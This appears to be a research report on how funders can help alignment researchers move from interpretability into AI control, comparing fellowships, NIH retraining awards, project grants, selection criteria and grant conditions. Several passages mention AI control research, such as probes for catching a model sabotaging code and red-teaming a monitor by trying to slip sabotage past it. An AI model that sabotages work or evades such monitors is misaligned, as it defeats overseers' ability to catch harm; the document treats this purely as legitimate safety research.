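A retraining fellowship provides a mentor and a project, which a free stipend does not. Three established fellowships are MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Pivotal's research fellowship in London. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the terms for the cohort starting in January 2027. Anthropic describes its January cohort on its Alignment Science Blog and lists the pay in its job description for the May and July 2026 cohorts. Pivotal's terms here are the ones it published for its summer 2026 cohort.

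| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | Pivotal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 12 weeks | 4 months | 9 weeks |
| Pay | $1,600 a week | $3,850 a week in the US | £6,000 in total, or £8,000 for a senior fellow |
| Compute | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks | About $15,000 a month | £2,500 or more in the previous cohort |
| Living costs | Housing, travel, weekday lunch and dinner | None listed beyond the stipend and benefits | Travel, weekday meals, £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London |
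| Extension | 6 or 12 months | Possible | Up to 6 months |
| Experience required | None in AI safety | No PhD, machine learning experience or papers | None stated; separate grade for senior fellows |

The MATS compute budget comes from MATS's announcement of the same cohort, and the Pivotal figure comes from *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025).

A specialist with five years' experience could apply to any of these programmes, but their descriptions mostly fit people who are less established or new to the field. MATS invites people at a wide range of career stages, and Pivotal pays its senior fellows a third more. However, MATS looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook", and a researcher with several well-known alignment papers is unlikely to be overlooked. Anthropic wants people who are excited to "transition into full-time empirical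 AI safety research", which the specialist already does. Harvard FAS Career Services described Pivotal's fellows as early-career researchers and professionals in a notice for an earlier cohort. The University of Southern California's engineering school also advertises Anthropic's January cohort on its careers site (USC Viterbi, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, 2026).

MATS nevertheless suits researchers who are changing areas, because it divides fellows into streams, each built around a research agenda and led by one or more mentors. An interpretability specialist can therefore apply directly to work on control. Applicants and streams rank each other before MATS makes an offer. If accepted, she would meet her mentor for at least an hour a week, and most fellows also see a research manager weekly. By the end, someone in control research would know her work well enough to recommend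 it, which a stipend alone can't provide.

The 12-week MATS programme is too short to cover a year of retraining, but with a 12-month extension it would last almost 15 months. MATS says that about three quarters of fellows continue into an extension, and it bases the decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. Pivotal reports that it accepted about 90% of extension applications in its last cohort.

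Pay varies widely. The MATS stipend works out at $83,200 a year, less than half of the $182,000 in the earlier budget, although free housing makes up some of the difference. Anthropic's fellowship pays the equivalent of about $200,000 a year and provides $60,000 in compute funding over four months. At that rate of pay, many specialists could move for four months without losing income. But fellows mainly use publicly available models and tools, so the fellowship doesn't replace the access someone gives up by leaving an AI company. Fellows also need their own right to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

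The matching process can also keep a researcher in the field she is trying to leave. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects to the fellows, and interpretability is one of the areas on offer. A mentor who wants a paper in four months has good reason to want an experienced interpretability researcher on an interpretability project. If the researcher accepts, she will have a productive four months but won't have changed fields. She should settle which agenda she will work on before she accepts a place.

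The timetable is awkward too. MATS closed applications on 6 September for a programme that begins on 19 January, and it sends offers in early to mid-November. She waits about two months for a decision, and she has to keep her job or find a bridge for more than four months before the programme starts. Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants. A specialist should have better odds, but she can't plan her year on the assumption that she'll get a place.

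MATS expects 40 hours a week but considers 20 for exceptionally strong candidates with significant other responsibilities. The part-time option could let a specialist keep her job if her employer agrees to half-time work, though the stipend is reduced proportionally, and people who need a US visa can participate part-time only if they do so remotely or from the UK.

On balance, a fellowship is a good choice for a specialist who has the research skills but lacks contacts in the new agenda. It is a poor choice for a team leader with children at school in another city, or for someone who would find it hard to take direction from a less experienced mentor.

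### Retraining awards for established scientists

In biomedical science, NIH's *The Career Enhancement Award (K18)* describes a mentored award for associate and full professors, who must supply three to five reference letters. One current version covers research on hearing, balance, smell, taste, voice, speech and language. NIH says its purpose is to let established investigators "augment or redirect their research programs" by learning new skills.

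The *Career Enhancement Award for Stem Cell Research (K18)* from NIDDK, the NIH institute for diabetes, digestive and kidney diseases, supported scientists who wanted to start using stem cells. It lasted six months to a year, or two years with a good justification. Recipients had to spend at least half their time on classroom and laboratory training, and find a stem cell expert at their own institution or another to sponsor them.

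Myers said he knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories, but these awards come close. NIDDK described its version in 2009, more than a decade before his paper appeared, and an earlier NIH call offered support to experienced scientists who wanted "to make changes in their research careers". His claim is more accurate if "simply" is read strictly, because a K18 requires the scientist to acquire particular skills, often for a subject that the institute has chosen. Only five NIH institutes accepted K18 applications in 2009.

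Other fields have comparable schemes. The Mellon Foundation's New Directions Fellowships have paid for humanities scholars to train formally outside their own discipline. The US National Science Foundation's Mid-Career Advancement programme has given established scientists time to learn from a research partner.

Good evidence that such awards redirect people to new topics is scarcer. Pomeroy-Carter, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of a mid-career investigator career development award*, assessed one group of K18 awards by whether the recipients could obtain further NIH research funding. That is a sensible test of whether scientists remain competitive after retraining, but they could pass it with a grant on their old topic.

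The half-time rule is the part most worth copying in alignment. If the employer of the specialist on $200,000 agreed to keep her for half the week, a funder could pay the other $100,000 a year while she learned AI control with a sponsor. A full year of retraining would take two calendar years and cost the funder $200,000, slightly more than the $182,000 stipend. She would lose no salary, keep publishing in her old agenda and have a job to return to if the move failed.

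The arrangement depends on an employer who agrees to it, and a researcher at a small nonprofit may not have a tenured professor's job security. The arrangement is also slow, so anyone who shares Zabel's worry that few useful months may be left would rather retrain full-time and accept the risk.

### Paying for research in the new agenda

A project grant pays a specialist to do research in the agenda she wants to join. It can cover both income and compute, and the funder expects her to produce results while she is changing fields. Good results also give her some standing in the new field. The hard part is getting the grant, because she has to persuade a funder that she can do work she hasn't done before.

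Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. Grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million. Grants for single projects, which usually last six months to two years, could pay for salaries and research expenses. Open Philanthropy welcomed both experts and people who had "barely thought about" a topic, and said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do impactful work. The call has since closed.

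A call like this also shows specialists which areas the funder prefers. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas, including control evaluations, and advised applicants with several options to choose a starred one if they could. It warned of a high bar for conceptual research on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, so a specialist who wanted to move from experiments to either would have had a harder time getting funded.

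A project in activation monitoring, one of the 21 areas, shows how to shorten the move. Researchers in this area train probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, to catch the model taking harmful actions. An interpretability specialist may already know how to build a probe, but she would have to learn how to test it as a safeguard in a control experiment. She could be useful from the first month and finish with a result that control researchers have a reason to read. Funders who want the short moves that Myers's results favour could ask for projects that overlap with applicants' existing skills in this way.

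The application starts with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks, suggested six weeks for writing the full proposal, and aimed to decide about two months after receiving it. An applicant who used all the suggested time would wait about four months for a decision, longer than the median gap that pushed biomedical researchers out of their jobs.

Other project funders ask for more at the start. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to pass on to academics and independent researchers. *Grantmaking* says that FAR.AI had limited capacity to evaluate proposals, so it could consider only researchers nominated by experts, though it planned to open public calls. The four grantees it lists are all at universities. Nomination saves the funder work but favours people whom experts already associate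 with the topic. The experts who know an interpretability specialist best will tend to nominate her for interpretability.

The UK AI Security Institute launched its Challenge Fund in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute asked for research that would not happen without the money, and assigned each shortlisted applicant a staff sponsor to help improve the proposal, which is valuable to a newcomer to a research agenda. However, applicants had to be at an eligible university or nonprofit, so a specialist who had left her job to retrain could not apply on her own. The institute also paid monthly in arrears after milestone reports, and made a single advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. An institution can cover expenses while it waits for payment more easily than someone who has just given up her salary.

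Project grants favour people who can already produce results in the new area. A specialist making a short move can apply for one straight away. For a longer move, a project grant makes more sense as the second payment, after a stipend or fellowship has funded the work for a pilot result she can put in the proposal.

### Whether to fund organisations first

EA Funds would put some of this money elsewhere. It argues for the Transformative AI Fund on the grounds that organisations are scarcer than support for individuals. It expects that shortage to get worse, citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending in the US. Organisations can spend that much because they hire people and run projects, but they take time to build, and Ransohoff thinks the next 12 to 18 months are especially important.

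EA Funds thinks more people would try to start something if doing so were less risky, though it accepts that money can't create good founders. A would-be founder has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and whether a pilot goes ahead often depends on a first grant of $25,000. EA Funds expects most of these projects to achieve little and is counting on a few large successes to justify funding the rest.

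The argument is fairly strong for specialists. A stipend cannot remove the risk of having no post at the end, whereas a new control organisation with three vacancies removes it for three people. If the organisation will also train them on the job, they don't need transition grants. Paying for 20 people to retrain when the field has five vacancies mostly increases the number of applicants for those vacancies.

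But a new organisation is unlikely to spend its first grant on a researcher who needs a year to become useful. Its founders will prefer someone who can already run control experiments, and the specialist may need an income while she learns to do that. EA Funds says that its applicants may choose a PhD or a secure job that does less good if they can't get money in time. The specialist may similarly stay in her current job, working on the agenda she wants to leave.

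A funder should spend its next dollar on retraining people if control organisations have money but can't find experienced applicants, and on organisations if capable people have retrained but can't find posts. It can find out which is the case by asking a few employers how many good applicants they turned away last year and whether they would hire a particular specialist after six months of training.

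Such an offer, even a conditional one, would improve any of the four forms of support. Except where noted, the table is for a specialist who doesn't have one.

| Specialist | Best form of support | Reason | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her contract ends next month, and a control team has offered her a job that starts in three months | Bridge, about $45,500 | She needs income and already has a post in the new agenda | The offer falls through and she goes back to interpretability |
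| She has good research skills and savings but knows nobody in control | Fellowship with an extension | A mentor gives her a project and can recommend her afterwards | The mentor puts her on an interpretability project |
| She can already build probes and wants to test them as safeguards against a misbehaving model | Project grant that includes compute | Her skills carry over, so she can produce results early | The decision takes months, or evaluators doubt her record in control |
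| She wants to move from experiments to mathematical theory and supports a family | Stipend with a paid adviser, half-time if her employer agrees | She needs a long period of study without having to promise results | She keeps working on experiments, or finishes her training and finds no post |

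## Selecting applicants and setting conditions

Funders who pay researchers to change research agendas usually choose applicants based on a form, a few documents and a conversation. BlueDot publishes the fullest account of its selection procedure, but the procedure suits newcomers better than it suits an interpretability specialist who wants to move to AI control.

### From the form to the first payment

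The form takes about 45 minutes. Applicants describe their recent work, link to the best of it, and list the milestones they expect to reach. They also give a simple budget and a theory of change, an account of how their work could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The specialist can attach more work to her application than most applicants can, but nearly all of it is about interpretability. Her papers show that she can complete a research project, but not that she can design a control experiment. BlueDot prefers evidence from AI safety or biosecurity but will consider strong analogous work, so the papers give her application some support.

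She has more trouble showing that she is "already moving". BlueDot wants concrete recent action, and most of hers has been in interpretability, because that is her job. A programmer who has spent her evenings on a course and a small replication can show this more easily.

BlueDot also looks for people who notice when an approach is failing and adapt, and a specialist has the advantage here. Most newcomers can only promise to do that, but she can write down what she expected interpretability to achieve by now, what she saw instead, and why that changed her mind. Writing this is awkward, since her referees probably still believe in the interpretability agenda.

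After an applicant submits the form, BlueDot checks whether a different grant would suit the request better. It directs people who mainly want to fund a new project or organisation to its Seed Grants. A specialist who fills her application with the control experiment she wants to run may be mistaken for one of them. She should start with her career change and present the experiment as the way she will learn.

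If the application looks promising, BlueDot may read a work sample, ask a follow-up question, consult an expert or contact a referee. A specialist's history hurts her most at this step, because the people who know her best can vouch for her persistence and her code, but not for her judgement about control. An interpretability expert would probably say that she is good and should stay in the field.

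Evaluators rely on other people's opinions more than applicants may expect. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund granted $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on alignment (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, had engaged relatively little with her main research agenda and found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied partly on positive references and partly on her contributions to other discussions.

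Habryka also recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner, another alignment researcher, although he had long disagreed with Turner's choice of directions. The quality of the work won him over, because it had produced more insight than he expected from that approach. This is encouraging for specialists, since at least one experienced evaluator was willing to back a good researcher on an agenda he doubted.

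The applicant still needs one referee who works on AI control. Among the PhD applicants whom Xiang and colleagues studied, the penalty for changing subject seemed much smaller when a referee worked in the new field. The applicant can get this reference before she applies by asking a control researcher to criticise a small experiment she has run. A funder can get much the same information by sending her work sample to a control researcher rather than to someone who already knows her.

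BlueDot then interviews selected applicants about whatever it is still unsure of in their plan, their reasoning or their ability to carry out the plan. With a specialist, I expect the doubt to be whether she understands the new agenda as the people working on it do. The interviewer could resolve much of this doubt by giving her a published control protocol and asking how she would break it.

Successful applicants and BlueDot agree on the grant's amount, length and any milestones, and then BlueDot arranges payment. Milestones matter more for a specialist than for a newcomer. "Publish a paper" is a poor milestone for a specialist, because she could meet it by finishing a paper she started two years ago.

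Project funders select differently. UK AISI, the institute behind the Challenge Fund, received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and rejected about seven in eight before shortlisting 101. Staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and the institute funded 60. A specialist with a good idea but no record in its area would be most at risk of rejection at the first stage, before staff could help her.

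### Two tests of need

Coefficient Giving looks for people who can't otherwise find sufficient funding, or whose other funding comes with significant restrictions. It may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support. BlueDot asks what its money would change, such as the timing, focus, ambition or quality of the move, or the chance that it happens at all. It doesn't require the move to be impossible without the money.

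Coefficient Giving's test keeps it from spending money that another funder would have spent, but it can pass weak applicants and fail strong ones. An applicant whom several funders have turned down passes easily, though some of those funders may have had good reasons. A stronger applicant with another offer may fail, even if that offer would pay for only half the time she needs. People also learn to apply to the strictest funder first, before they have offers to declare. Because the test concerns funding, someone with large savings who would have changed careers without a grant can still pass.

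The clause about restrictions is unusually helpful to specialists. Suppose a specialist has two more years of funding that she may spend only on interpretability, but she wants to work on something else. She can fairly argue that this is a significant restriction.

BlueDot's question identifies applicants whom Coefficient Giving's test would miss, such as a specialist who could move on her savings in a year but could start next month with a grant. Its weakness is that almost anyone can answer it, because more money nearly always makes a plan faster or more ambitious. An articulate applicant will also describe the difference better than a less articulate one who needs the money more. Funders can also overvalue an earlier start. If a specialist would have moved in six months anyway, the funder should credit the grant with bringing her move forward by six months, not with the rest of her career.

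Asking applicants to show that they have already begun moving into a new area, such as AI control, favors people who have time to work on it. That time is easiest to find for people with savings, a flexible employer and no children, who are also the most likely to switch without a grant. Someone whose contract forbids outside research, or who spends her weekends caring for a parent, has less to show and may need the grant more. Yet a funder can't simply drop the requirement, because recent work is among the best evidence that a person can do what she proposes.

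A small grant before the large one would ease the problem. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* have a 15-minute application and a decision in about five days. With $3,000 for computing power and some childcare, a specialist could run a pilot experiment while keeping her job. She may need to have started the experiment already, since BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes the bar as concrete work in progress that a specific cost is holding up.

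The Long-Term Future Fund considered something similar. It published a fictionalised list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, to show donors how high its bar for funding was. One was $6,000 for a person with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. A specialist who has done this kind of weekend work can also answer BlueDot's question about need precisely, by naming the experiment she can't finish at weekends.

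### Which conditions keep people away

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asks grantees to report other income and may adjust the grant in response. The detailed rules are in Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, which also cover independent study and career transitions.

| Condition | BlueDot | Coefficient Giving | Likely effect on a salaried specialist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
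| Other work during the grant | No full-time or part-time role alongside it | Allowed, but the grant runs longer or shrinks | Large: she may have to resign before testing the move |
| Reporting | Weekly updates, check-ins and a final report | Must report other income | Small |
| Starting a full-time job early | Return what is left | Return a share for the time left | Small |
| Master's or PhD | Generally not | Yes | Small, except for a long move into theory |
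| Location | Cannot send money to 23 countries | Open to applicants in any country | Decisive for those affected |

The full-time rule is the most likely to deter someone with a good job, and it excludes half-time arrangements like the K18's. BlueDot has a sensible reason for wanting full commitment, since a specialist who spends half her week with interpretability colleagues will find it hard to stop working on their problems. But the rule makes her take the biggest risk, leaving her job, first. Unpaid leave seems compatible with the rule, and she should ask BlueDot and her employer about it before she resigns.

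An applicant's visa may determine whether she can leave her job for a grant. Under its agreement, BlueDot does not employ the people it funds. If her right to stay in a country depends on working for her current employer, the grant can't replace that job as the basis for her visa.

Weekly updates are probably worth half an hour of a specialist's time, though a senior researcher may find them burdensome and faintly insulting. A specialist moving into AI control risks drifting back to her old papers, which is hard to do for long if she has to write down each week what she has done on control.

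Having to return unspent money shouldn't deter many people either, because they want a job in the new agenda. A specialist on $182,000 a year who finds a post after four months would return two thirds of the stipend and start earning a salary. But she would lose her cushion if the new post ended within weeks. A funder could let her keep one month's money, or hold her place open until she has passed probation.

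Open Philanthropy treats temporary work more flexibly. If a grantee joins a paid programme or takes a short job, it pauses the grant by default, for up to six months in total. For part-time work, it extends the grant by a week for every 40 paid hours. In its example, a grantee with $30,000 for six months of full-time study takes a 20-hour-a-week job for the last two months. She can study for a seventh month to make up the time, or stop on schedule and return $5,000. A specialist could therefore pause her grant for a 12-week fellowship and resume it afterwards.

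Under the same guidelines, a researcher cannot hold two overlapping grants to protect herself against a gap in funding. Open Philanthropy does not allow two funders to pay for the same purpose over the same months unless the other funder confirms that it intends to supplement the grant.

BlueDot can't send money to some countries, including China, India and Russia, so even strong applicants there have to look for funding elsewhere.

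### What size and length change

A grant's size and length, like its conditions, may influence who applies. Myers and Tham (2023) tested this with two thought experiments in a survey, reported in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. They emailed 131,672 people at about 150 large US research universities, and 4,388 (3.33%) completed the survey. The analysis covers 4,175 professors who do research.

In one experiment, each professor imagined receiving a research grant without having applied for it. Myers and Tham picked the amount at random from five values between $100,000 and $2 million, and the length from two to ten years. The professors chose the two most important changes the money would let them make, from a list of five. Overall, 61% chose expanding ongoing projects, 53% taking more risk, 36% working faster, 33% pursuing projects less related to their current work, and 17% being more accurate.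 For each option, Myers and Tham estimated:

chance of choosing it = *a* + *b* × ln(amount) + *c* × ln(length)

For projects less related to current work, *b* was −0.016. Doubling a grant made professors about 1.1 percentage points less likely to choose a new direction (0.016 × ln 2) and about 1.8 points more likely to expand their existing work. The result for ongoing projects remains statistically significant after correcting for testing ten hypotheses, but the result for new directions does not. It is therefore weak evidence that large grants discourage redirection, and it doesn't suggest that they encourage it. Grant length had no detectable effect on whether professors chose new directions.

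Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks than untenured ones. That suggests extra years help most when a person already has a secure job, so a transition funder has reason to consider a specialist's right to return to her employer as well as the length of the grant. All these effects are small. Myers and Tham estimate that changing a grant's size or length by 15–30%, about what funders might realistically do, would shift any strategy by one or two points.

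The other experiment asked what professors would trade. Each saw a shorter grant with its amount, then a longer one without, and named the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that a grant of amount *A* lasting *D* years is worth

value = α × *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ)

and estimated γ at 0.77, so a 1% larger grant was worth more than three times as much to a professor as a 1% longer one. Two grants are equally attractive when

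*A*₂ = *A*₁ × (*D*₁/*D*₂)^((1−γ)/γ)

Professors would give up about $57,000 of the average shorter grant, $782,000 over three and a half years, to have it last one more year. Excluding the respondents who most valued extra time lowers that amount to between $34,000 and $54,000.

Professors differed a good deal, however. Myers and Tham combined five characteristics that should make money matter more than time, including tolerance for risk and ability to raise funds elsewhere, and divided the sample into fifths. The fifth expected to care least about money relative to time would give up $71,000 for another year, compared with $44,000 for the fifth expected to care most. A longer, smaller grant should therefore attract people who are more cautious and have fewer other sources of funding. Myers and Tham conclude from this, and from the small effects on strategy, that grant design probably has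 more effect on who applies than on how recipients work.

The conclusion is inferred from preferences people stated with no money at stake, not from watching them apply. The low response rate is less worrying than it looks, because respondents resembled non-respondents on the available measures and statistically correcting for who answered made little difference.

The bigger problem with applying this to transition grants is that these were professors with salaries, and the hypothetical money was for research. A specialist who has resigned lives on her grant, and its length is the time she has to find a job. She would surely give up more than 7% of it for another year. But I think the conclusion about selection still applies, probably more strongly. A three-month grant that requires full-time work will mostly draw people with savings or people making a short move, whatever the application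 page says.

### Instalments and changes of plan

The Long-Term Future Fund lists $60,000 for six months of independent AI safety research among the grants it narrowly accepted or rejected. That is $120,000 a year, two thirds of the rate calculated earlier for a specialist leaving a $200,000 job. Six months is a reasonable guess for a short transition, but a funder can't know in advance whether it will be enough.

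Paying in instalments limits what the funder loses if the move fails, but if done carelessly, it also shifts risk to the person who has resigned. If she has three months' money and learns in week 12 that there will be no more, she has to take the first job she can get, probably in interpretability. The funder can prevent this by setting the date and criteria for its decision on further funding at the start, and by promising a couple of months' pay if it decides to stop.

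Grantees also change their plans for good reasons. Bryce Cai received a Coefficient Giving grant to spend three to six months on introductory projects in areas such as interpretability and control. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then offered him an internship, and Coefficient Giving supported him in dropping the original plan.

ACX Grants, the grant programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten, has allowed grantees to make much larger changes of direction. According to *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, it funded a small team to write software that would check the design of drug trials. The team made its method about ten million times more efficient and showed the software to American and European regulators. After GPT-4 came out, the team switched to interpretability and attacks on language models under the name Confirm Labs. Another grantee lost an election and now works on AI policy at a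 think tank.

The programme "(almost) always approves" of moves into AI safety, which is easy to say when the funder already favours that field. Its grantees all came from other fields, and an alignment specialist needs a slightly different freedom. If she moves from interpretability to control and finds that another agenda new to her suits her better, the funder should let her pursue it. If she goes back to interpretability, that may be the right decision, but she is no longer making the transition the grant was meant to support. One Astral Codex Ten grantee, who was studying the brain, found the work harder than he had expected, moved on to something else and returned the money.

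### When the funder is the problem

Even a careful applicant can be left waiting for a reply. Bergal and colleagues put the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time at 29 days, which is respectable for a fund run largely by part-time managers. But applications had grown from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and a median doesn't show the longest waits. In the comments under the report, one person who had applied in April 2023 said they had since written twice and heard nothing. A fund manager apologised for missing the emails.

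The fund was also running short of money. In early July 2023 it had about $993,000 in reserve, after spending roughly $1 million a month that spring. The managers temporarily put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above their bar, even though they thought these grants were worth making. They had already raised the bar at the end of 2022, and 28% of the grants made earlier that year would not have met the new one. When a commenter asked whether the applicants on hold knew, a manager replied that he planned to tell them that week.

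Turner's $220,000 grant had been approved but not yet paid when Bergal and colleagues wrote about it, so a specialist should keep her job until the first payment arrives.

Applicants also face uncertainty about renewal. The fund had supported Turner every year from 2019 to 2022 before that grant, with about $30,000 in each of the last three years. A run of small grants lets a funder learn about a person cheaply, and in his case it ended in a full year's stipend. But the researcher has to ask for money every year, with no promise of renewal. Coefficient Giving's programme, by contrast, had a default expectation of a one-off grant, according to Mathieu Putz, who was writing when the foundation was still Open Philanthropy. That is clearer, but a specialist whose move takes longer than planned has to find funding for the extra months elsewhere.

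A charity that pays individuals must also be able to show that the money serves its charitable purposes. The Long-Term Future Fund's lawyers asked it to publish a note explaining how grants for learning new skills met this requirement, along with a list of eligibility criteria. The list covered people starting their careers, considering a career change or with several years' experience. A commenter objected that this seemed to include everyone. A fund manager admitted that parts of the text were a compromise with other people in the parent organisation and might confuse readers.

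That friction contributed to the fund's closure in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh adds that EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism are working on smoother procedures for the successor. Recipients have to handle some of the paperwork themselves whatever the funder does. BlueDot, a British organisation, does not issue American tax forms or give tax advice, so a US grantee should pay for an hour with an accountant before agreeing the budget.

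### A specimen grant

Suppose the interpretability specialist earns $200,000 at an AI company and wants to work on control. She has spent four weekends, funded by a small grant, testing whether a probe can detect a model sabotaging code. A control researcher has read the result and agreed to advise her. Her employer will give her six months' unpaid leave. Her stipend is $182,000 a year under the pay rule worked out earlier.

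| Item | Amount | When the funder pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stipend, months 1–3 | $45,500 | Before her leave begins |
| Stipend, months 4–6 | $45,500 | After the decision in week 12 |
| Adviser, two hours a week at $150 an hour | $7,800 | Monthly |
| Compute | $10,000 | As she needs it |
| Reserve, two months' stipend | $30,333 | If the funder stops the grant in week 12, or she has no post in week 26 |

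The funder can spend at most about $139,000. If she finds a post just as the six months end, the funder spends about $109,000. If it stops the grant in week 12, with half the compute used, it will have spent about $84,000, including the reserve.

| Week | Milestone | How the funder checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | She has handed over or shelved her unfinished interpretability papers | Weekly update |
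| 5 | She has reproduced a published control experiment | Her adviser reruns part of it |
| 11 | She has tested her probe against a colleague who tries to get sabotage past it, and compared it with a model that simply reads the code | Short write-up and code |
| 12 | Decision point | Call with her and her adviser |
| 20 | She has run a second experiment of her own design and sent it to three control teams | Their comments |
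| 26 | She has a control post, or has applied for a project grant with these results as the pilot | Final report |

In week 12, the funder asks the adviser whether he would choose to work with the grantee again and how much of the experiment was her own idea by the end. The funder doesn't ask whether the probe worked, because a well-run test that shows a safeguard failing is a useful result in control research. If her stipend depended on success, she would also have a reason to test her own probe less rigorously.

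If the answers are good, she gets funding for the next three months. If she has done well but now prefers another agenda that is new to her, she and the funder rewrite the remaining milestones. If she has struggled, or has quietly gone back to interpretability, the funder stops the grant and pays the reserve. She can then return to her old job when her leave ends.

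## Who has received the money and what became of them

A grant for an alignment researcher to switch research agendas would have been unusual at the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund paid out 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, about two fifths of the 820 or more that EA Funds counts over the fund's lifetime. Bergal and colleagues published one-line summaries of most of the grants from that period. None of the summaries describes such a switch, although nearly half of those for alignment work are too short to rule one out.

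### How the grants divide

The published table has 261 rows and ranges from pathogen detection to a video game about switching off an AI. The counts below cover only grants to individuals and small teams for technical alignment research, or for study that could lead to it. They leave out AI governance, biosecurity, events, outreach and new organisations. That leaves 137 grants worth $4.73 million, which fall into four categories:

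- Entry, if the recipient will take a course or degree, build skills, test their fit for the work or move into it from elsewhere.
- Continuation, if the recipient is carrying on with a project, following on from a fellowship or working on an agenda they were already known for.
- Redirection, if the summary suggests a move between alignment agendas.
- Unclear, if the summary names a topic or a project but not what the recipient did before.

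| Category | Grants | Share of grants | Total | Share of money | Average grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | 56 | 41% | $1.28 million | 27% | $23,000 |
| Continuation | 16 | 12% | $1.38 million | 29% | $86,000 |
| Redirection, possibly | 1 | 1% | $4,300 | 0.1% | $4,300 |
| Unclear | 64 | 47% | $2.07 million | 44% | $32,000 |

Another reader would probably put a few grants in different rows. For example, eleven of the entry grants support students on degree courses, and a doctoral student may already be a specialist. Without those eleven, there would still be 45 entry grants, almost three times as many as continuation grants.

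Only one grant may have helped existing safety researchers change their research agenda. It gave David Lindner and Jeremy Scheurer $4,300 to attend an interpretability programme at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both were already doing safety research on how models learn from human feedback. The programme could have been a step towards a new agenda, but they could equally have spent a useful few weeks there and then returned to their earlier work.

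One of the grants that the table counts as entry may be a better candidate for redirection. Magdalena Wache received $62,040 for nine months of part-time work to test her fit for theoretical research. This was a redirection if she had been doing alignment experiments until then, but entry if she was new to the field.

The unclear grants include $30,103 for "Research on AI safety" and $209,501 for two years of technical work on the risks of large models. Some of these recipients may have been changing research agendas. But 28 of the 64 grants were for less than $15,000, which would pay the specialist in the earlier budget for less than a month.

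Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million across all the fund's areas, asked that their grants not be reported publicly. In the previous round, only 2 of 34 had asked (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, 2021). One commenter guessed that most were individuals who didn't want their income or research to turn up in a Google search. A specialist might also want privacy if she hadn't yet told her colleagues that she was losing faith in their agenda.

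Open Philanthropy's published records are even less informative. *Support for career development and transitions* gives a single sum, $6,725,013, for grants to individuals from 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy also recommended $753,162 for career transitions among people who had held grants from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. Some of them had presumably been doing alignment research already, and the total doesn't show how many used the money to change careers rather than continue their existing work.

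### Newcomers and established researchers

The entry grants covered very different lengths of time. Brian Porter received $60,000 for a year's move from academic philosophy to alignment, and Simon Möller received $65,000 to spend six months on a published curriculum and a project. Someone with PhD-level training in mathematics received $5,300 for three months and planned to replicate an interpretability paper in that time. Gerold Csendes received $8,200 to move from making AI systems more capable to making them safe. His move may have needed less retraining than some moves between alignment agendas, but it still added someone to the field.

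Many of the continuation grants also went to people new to the field. Seven of the sixteen paid for work that followed the MATS fellowship, then called SERI MATS. The largest of these, $167,480, went to a team of four who wanted to extend a method for detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, liked their references but worried that none of the four had an established research record.

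Only four of the continuation grants went to researchers already known for a particular kind of alignment work. Alexander Turner received two, and Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth received one each. The four grants totaled about $615,000, or 45% of the continuation money.

Kosoy's $100,000 grant supported her existing work on a mathematical theory of how agents learn. The fund had made her a similar grant in 2020. The new one covered half her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half.

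Turner's case is less simple. His $220,000 was for shard theory, an account of how the rewards a system receives in training shape the values it ends up with, and for interpretability work on systems trained that way. He had already begun on shard theory, so the grant was for continuation. But the fund's earlier grants to him were for quite different work:

| Year | What the fund paid Turner for |
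| --- | --- |
| 2019 | Theory of AI systems that optimise only mildly and accept correction |
| 2020 | When and why AI designs would seek power |
| 2021 | A formal account of how to avoid side effects |
| 2022 | A supplement to a research fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley |
| 2023 | With a team, understanding and controlling what drives a trained network's decisions |
| 2023 | Shard theory and interpretability, the $220,000 grant |

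Over four years, Turner went from proving theorems about hypothetical agents to experimenting on trained networks. The fund supported him throughout, though none of its grants was for changing direction. Oliver Habryka backed him for the quality of his work rather than his choice of research directions, so Turner was free to choose what to work on next.

Logan Smith had similar freedom. In January 2022 he received $40,000 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers. By September he had received another $40,000 for continued work on shard theory. In 2023 he and his team published results on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) says that the fund had supported him for two years at $40,000 every six months. It praises the sparse autoencoder work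 in its entry for a grant for language-model tools.

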